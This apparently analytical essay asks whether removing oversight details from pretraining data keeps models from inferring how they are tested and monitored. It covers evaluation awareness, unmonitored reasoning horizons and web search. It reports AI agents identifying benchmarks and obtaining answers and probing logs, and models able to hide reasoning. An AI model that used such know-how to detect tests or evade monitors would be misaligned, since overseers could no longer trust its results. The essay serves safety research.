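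They then gave the models 4,174 short scenarios, each offering one aligned and one misaligned action. On questions based on articles, the unfiltered model chose the misaligned action 45 percent of the time and the filtered model 31 percent. On questions based on textbooks, the figures were 40 and 22 percent. Adding synthetic documents about well-behaved AIs to the unfiltered data reduced the rates more than filtering did, to 9 and 6 percent.

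So the text a model reads about AI can change what it chooses. The study's main results don't show whether either model could recognise a test, and nobody asked the models to predict what one would look like. A two-option question also gives the model possible answers to pick from, which a rederivation trial would have to withhold so that the model had to produce its own.

The bigger obstacle is that the filter removed alignment concepts along with operational details, whereas partial exclusion would keep the concepts. If the filtered model couldn't describe a honeypot, one could fairly object that it had never learned why anyone would want one. Still, the filtered model is close to the right baseline for the missing experiment.

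Historical models could serve as an even stricter baseline. *A Language Model from 1913* compares several whose training texts end between 1875 and 1930, long before anyone tested a language model. A prompt could explain the purpose of oversight to such a model and ask how to carry it out. If no modern text had leaked into the training data, any sensible answer would have to draw on practices such as school exams and bank audits. But the largest of these models has 13 billion parameters, and they all reason poorly, so a poor answer would be little evidence that a more capable model couldn't infer the form of a test.

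The models by O'Brien, Tice and two co-authors that lack information relevant to subverting oversight look more suitable as the filtered models in a trial, but researchers would first have to establish which alignment concepts the filter left in the training data.

Tice and colleagues think that filtering may remain important for some material, such as detailed discussion of how developers monitor a model's reasoning, which could help a model infer when someone is reading it. They didn't test that kind of selective filter. They also point out that their models are far behind the frontier and can't carry out long tasks with tools, so even a well-designed trial with these models would be better evidence about the method than about today's best systems.

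Such a trial needn't take much compute. Pretraining one of these models took about 20,000 hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, but the team has released the models and the filtered data. It also found that documents added in the last 1 percent of training could change a model's choices considerably. An outside group could therefore briefly train the filtered model on alignment concepts, without any operational details, and ask it how it would expect to be tested.

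## If a model can infer some details, what does removing them still achieve?

Step 5 of the objection holds only if inference gives the model about as much as the documents would have. Let p be the probability that a model holds a correct and usable detail of its oversight after training on the documents, and r the probability that it holds the same detail after training without them. Then

benefit of removal = p − r

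Removing a detail is pointless only if the model is almost as likely to know it after removal (probability r) as it would be without removal (probability p). Most versions of the objection argue only that r is well above zero. If p is 0.9 and r is 0.5, the model can still work out the detail half of the time, but removal keeps it from knowing the detail in 4 cases out of 10.

Even with the documents, p is below 1, because a model may forget what it read or never use it. *The Missing Half* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers mixed documents with background information into a simulated pretraining corpus for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, then ran reinforcement learning without repeating the information. With enough of these documents, the model behaved harmfully because of what it had read, but at a mixing ratio of 10 percent, the researchers saw no such effect. Writing about oversight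 makes up far less than 10 percent of a real corpus, so for small models p may already be so low that filtering can't reduce it much.

Larger models learn more from a few documents, so p probably rises with capability. But r rises too, as models get better at inference. Removing details should therefore help most with models that remember and use what they read but can't yet work out much of it themselves.

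### Five guesses at 80 percent

A model often needs several details before its knowledge of a test is of any use. Suppose it needs five and has an 80 percent chance of guessing each one correctly. If the guesses are independent, then

r = 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33

Suppose that a model trained on the documents has a 98 percent chance of knowing each detail, and so a 0.98⁵, or about 90 percent, chance of knowing all five. Removal lowers the chance of knowing a single detail by 18 percentage points, from 98 to 80 percent, but lowers the chance of knowing all five by about 57 points, from 90 to 33 percent. Someone who tested the details one at a time would see the model guess most of them and might wrongly conclude that removal had achieved very little.

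But the guesses are often not independent. A hardware-shop clerk who correctly guesses that the tester will return something can also guess that the tester will have no receipt and will ask about the returns policy. If getting the first detail right raises the chance for each of the other four to 95 percent, the chance of getting all five is 0.8 × 0.95⁴, or about 65 percent. If getting the first detail right guarantees the rest, the chance is 80 percent. A developer who builds every test from the same well-known template links the details and makes them easier to guess. Details chosen at random, such as which product the tester brings, stay independent.

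The model may also not need to get all five right. If its guesses are independent, it has a 74 percent chance of getting at least four right and a 94 percent chance of at least three. So compounding uncertainty is a strong argument for removing details if the model needs to know the whole test, but a weak one if a rough idea of it is enough.

### Is a guess as useful as a document?

A document can make a model confident, while a guess leaves it in doubt. Suppose a misaligned model would gain G by acting on a correct belief about its oversight and lose L by acting on a wrong one. Acting pays on average only if its confidence q is high enough:

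q > L ÷ (G + L)

If the loss is three times the gain, the model needs to be more than 75 percent confident to act. In the example, a model that had read the documents would be about 90 percent confident and would act. A model that had guessed all five details would be 33 percent confident, or 65 percent if the guesses were linked, and wouldn't act in either case. In *The case for removing alignment and ML research from the training dataset*, Millidge argues that an individual misaligned AI has "only one shot" at deceiving its overseers. If he is right, the loss is very large compared with the gain, and making the model even somewhat less confident could deter it.

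However, a model may lose almost nothing if it mistakes a real task for a test and behaves well, so even a vague suspicion that it is being tested is reason enough to behave well. A filter that removes only details won't prevent this, but a model this cautious would also behave well in much of its real use.

Keeping a model unsure of oversight details therefore helps most against misconduct that depends on exact knowledge of a check. It does much less to make test results trustworthy when a model would change its behavior merely because it suspects it is being tested.

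### How long would the benefit last?

Defenders of removal can argue that it helps with models of intermediate ability, which can use a detail they have read but can't infer it. Experiments on combining facts suggest that models go through such a stage. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports that GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B, like the models in the birth-year study, couldn't combine two newly learned, invented facts without writing out the steps, but could combine an invented fact with a real one. This exception matters because a model trained on filtered data might combine a stray mention of a test with what it already knows about testing in general.

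*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) found that models reliably combined two facts when their training covered the kind of second step required, but failed when it didn't, even though they knew both facts. If a filter removes most examples of people reasoning about particular tests, the model may lack practice at the second step.

But models are quickly getting better at this. In January 2026, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published results for questions about real facts that models had to answer immediately. Google's Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60 percent of two-step questions and 34 percent of three-step ones, compared with 31 and 7 percent for Claude Opus 4. In an informal test that September, GPT-6 Astra could often answer questions with four or five steps, while GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, managed about two or three. Models can work through longer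 chains when they write out their reasoning, which these tests didn't allow.

*Filtering vs finetuning*, a 2021 blog post about racist text, already predicted that filtering would work less well as models got better at generalising, because they would infer the intent behind a kind of essay they had never seen. Heidari and colleagues think evaluation awareness is unlikely to decline, since it appears to increase with model size.

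So the intermediate period may be short, and for the general form of a test it may already be over. Filtering can still be useful for a short period, because a developer trains each model separately and can drop the filter from the next one if it no longer helps. But the developer has to decide before pretraining, when it can only estimate what the model will be able to infer.

None of this applies to arbitrary details such as a pass mark, for which r stays low until the model finds new evidence.

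### Would overseers see the inference?

A model can recall a detail from its training data without writing anything, but it may have to write out its reasoning to infer one. Removing details could therefore be useful even if the model eventually inferred them correctly, because overseers could read that reasoning.

How well this works depends on how much a model can work out without writing down its reasoning. In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould and Woodruff tested 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, on 43 sets of tasks. They prevented the models from reasoning in writing before answering, then estimated each model's time horizon, which is how long a person typically needs for a task that the model gets right half the time.

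Ward and colleagues measured how much models could reason without writing it down. GPT-5.5's time horizon for such reasoning was about three minutes. Time horizons had doubled roughly every year since 2019, and if that trend continued, they would reach about 7 minutes by 2028 and 25 minutes by 2030. The researchers think three minutes might be enough to judge whether a scenario looks like a test, but probably not for complex long-term plans. They don't claim that current models are hiding any reasoning.

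GPT-6 Astra seems to be well ahead of that trend. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts its horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes, with a plausible range from 8 minutes to an hour. The estimate is rough because many of the tasks were too easy for the model, so the researchers had to assume how it would do on harder ones.

OpenAI also reported in September 2026 that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought than GPT-5.6 Sol does, and is less likely to include incriminating information there. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model card as describing a "substantial decrease" in monitorability. Most of this evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring. In OpenAI's other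 tests, Astra was less likely than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions. The findings therefore show that Astra could hide some reasoning from its overseers, but not that it ordinarily does.

Other developers may continue the trend. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses a looped Transformer, a design that passes information through the same layers repeatedly so the model can do more computation before it writes the next token. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* had proposed this design to help models combine facts. Several safety experts told Fortune they were less worried about Astra than about the precedent, because other companies might extend the technique until nobody could read their models' reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI's chief scientist to lead work on an industry standard.

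The argument from readable reasoning is therefore weakest for the details that are easiest to infer. A person who knows why developers test models could guess the general form of a test in a few minutes, and current models may be able to do the same without writing out their reasoning. A long inference from scattered clues would be more likely to appear in a model's written reasoning, but an inference made during training, as with City 50337, would not appear there.

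### What if the model can look it up?

Removal can work alongside other safeguards. Developers also train models to behave well and monitor what they do, and OpenAI describes its monitoring as an additional layer of protection. Suppose a model can attempt a kind of misconduct only if it knows all five details, and other safeguards miss 1 attempt in 10. With the documents in the training data, misconduct succeeds in 0.90 × 0.1, or 9 percent, of cases. Without them, it succeeds in about 3 percent. This calculation assumes that knowing the details doesn't help the model get past the other safeguards, and removal is more useful if it does.

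Web access can undo much of this benefit, because filtering the training data doesn't remove the documents from the web. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often research agents (models that search the web in many steps) come across material from the test they are taking. The study used six sets of medical questions and distinguished three kinds of leak: signs of the test in search results, the wording or source of a question, and the answer.

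All six sets had leaks. On MedMCQA, an older set that many websites have copied, the agents could find answers to nearly a quarter of the questions. Once the main agent had found an answer, it quickly abandoned its own reasoning and was right more than 95 percent of the time on most sets. On MedMCQA, its accuracy was 97.5 percent when it found the answer and 61.7 percent when it found only the question's context. The two groups of questions may have differed in difficulty, but the figures fit the idea that partial information is much less useful than the full document.

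Leaks raised overall scores by at most 4 percent, so a model with web access won't necessarily find everything, but it can find a good deal. In the BrowseComp case, Claude Opus 4.6 identified the benchmark it was working on and obtained answers to it, according to The Decoder.

An agent can also investigate its surroundings, as OpenAI's models did in the Hugging Face incident and ARIA's agents did when they tried to read the logs of earlier attempts. It then doesn't need a published description, because the evidence is in the system it's working on. Filtered models can also use information in their prompts nearly as well as unfiltered ones, so a model that missed a document in training is at little disadvantage once it finds that document.

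Removing a detail still helps when a model can search for it, because the model has to decide to search, whereas it can recall a detail from training without deciding to. A search also leaves a record that overseers can check. Wang, Zhang and their co-authors recommend making search records open to auditors, running tests in isolated environments, and using private or newly generated questions. A developer could also block the filtered pages in the model's search tool, although Wei's experience at Anthropic suggests this won't catch everything.

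Private test questions don't need filtering, since a model can't train on questions that nobody has published. Filtering therefore matters mainly for details that are already public and still in use, and for models that can't easily look them up.

### What does removal cost?

In an online discussion, an *Alignment Pretraining* co-author warned that filtering out text about misalignment would make models much worse at reasoning about AI. Such models could be less able to automate alignment research or advise policymakers and the public on the risks of highly capable AI. *Alignment Pretraining* favours adding examples of well-behaved AIs, but that wouldn't keep oversight details from the model.

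Another participant thought that filtering could even make models less aligned. Such a filter would remove much of what people have written about whether an AI's actions are good or bad. The participant gave the example of reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score in a way its developer didn't intend. A model that had never read about reward hacking might do it less often at first. But if it came across the behaviour in training anyway, it would have less context for recognising the problem and correcting itself. This is a conjecture, and the study's filtered models chose misaligned actions less often than the unfiltered ones.

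Both warnings are about broad filters. Partial exclusion would avoid most of these problems because the model could still read about reward hacking, the reasons for testing AI systems and the arguments about AI risk. It doesn't need to know a test's pass mark to explain to a policymaker why developers use staged tests, or a honeypot's script to understand that deception is wrong.

Removing the details still has drawbacks. A model that helps design tests needs information about which tests already exist and where they failed. Researchers could put the relevant papers in its prompt, but the model wouldn't bring up a paper they hadn't included. A policymaker might ask how thoroughly a particular company tests its products, and a model without the details might give a plausible but wrong answer, as the model trained on invented authors did.

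The removable compartments that Roland and colleagues developed could give safety researchers a version of the model with the oversight details for less than the cost of training a separate one. For five combinations of abilities, their method cost one-fifth as much as training five filtered models. By the same reasoning, producing one version with the details and one without would probably cost about half as much as training two models separately.

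Filtering also takes money and time. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes changes to pretraining data as potentially powerful, but notes that experiments with them can be expensive, error-prone and slow to give results. Losing the text is less of a concern than finding the details to remove, since O'Brien and colleagues removed a much larger share of a corpus with little harm to most test scores.

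Writers can make that easier by adding a canary string, a distinctive piece of text that marks a document to be left out of training. A filter can find the string easily. But Millidge points out that this leaves the decision to individual writers, and that few people know about the practice. A canary string also marks a whole document, so it doesn't help separate an argument from its appendix.

### When is removal worth it?

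Removal is worth doing if the expected harm it prevents is greater than its cost:

(p − r) × harm if the model has the detail > cost of removal

"Harm" here means the additional harm from the model having the detail. Nobody has measured these quantities for oversight, but the arguments above show what would make them larger or smaller.

| Condition | Removal is more likely to be worth doing | Removal is less likely to be worth doing |
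|---|---|---|
| Capability | The model can use details it has read but rarely infers them | The model can infer the details from the remaining text, perhaps without writing down its reasoning |
| Tools | The model has no web access, or its searches are restricted and recorded | The model can search the open web or freely explore the system that tests it |
| Kind of detail | Arbitrary choices in a published test that is still in use | The general form of a test, details that follow from a common template, or a test nobody uses any more |
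| Cost of filtering | The documents are easy to identify, and safety researchers can use another version of the model | The details are mixed with arguments worth keeping, and everyone has to use the filtered model |

Removing an arbitrary threshold from a very capable model's training data may be worthwhile, even if removing the general idea of a honeypot is useless. But if the model has open web access, it could look up the threshold in a published paper, and the filter would do little more than make it search. The developer would then gain more by changing the threshold and keeping the new one private.
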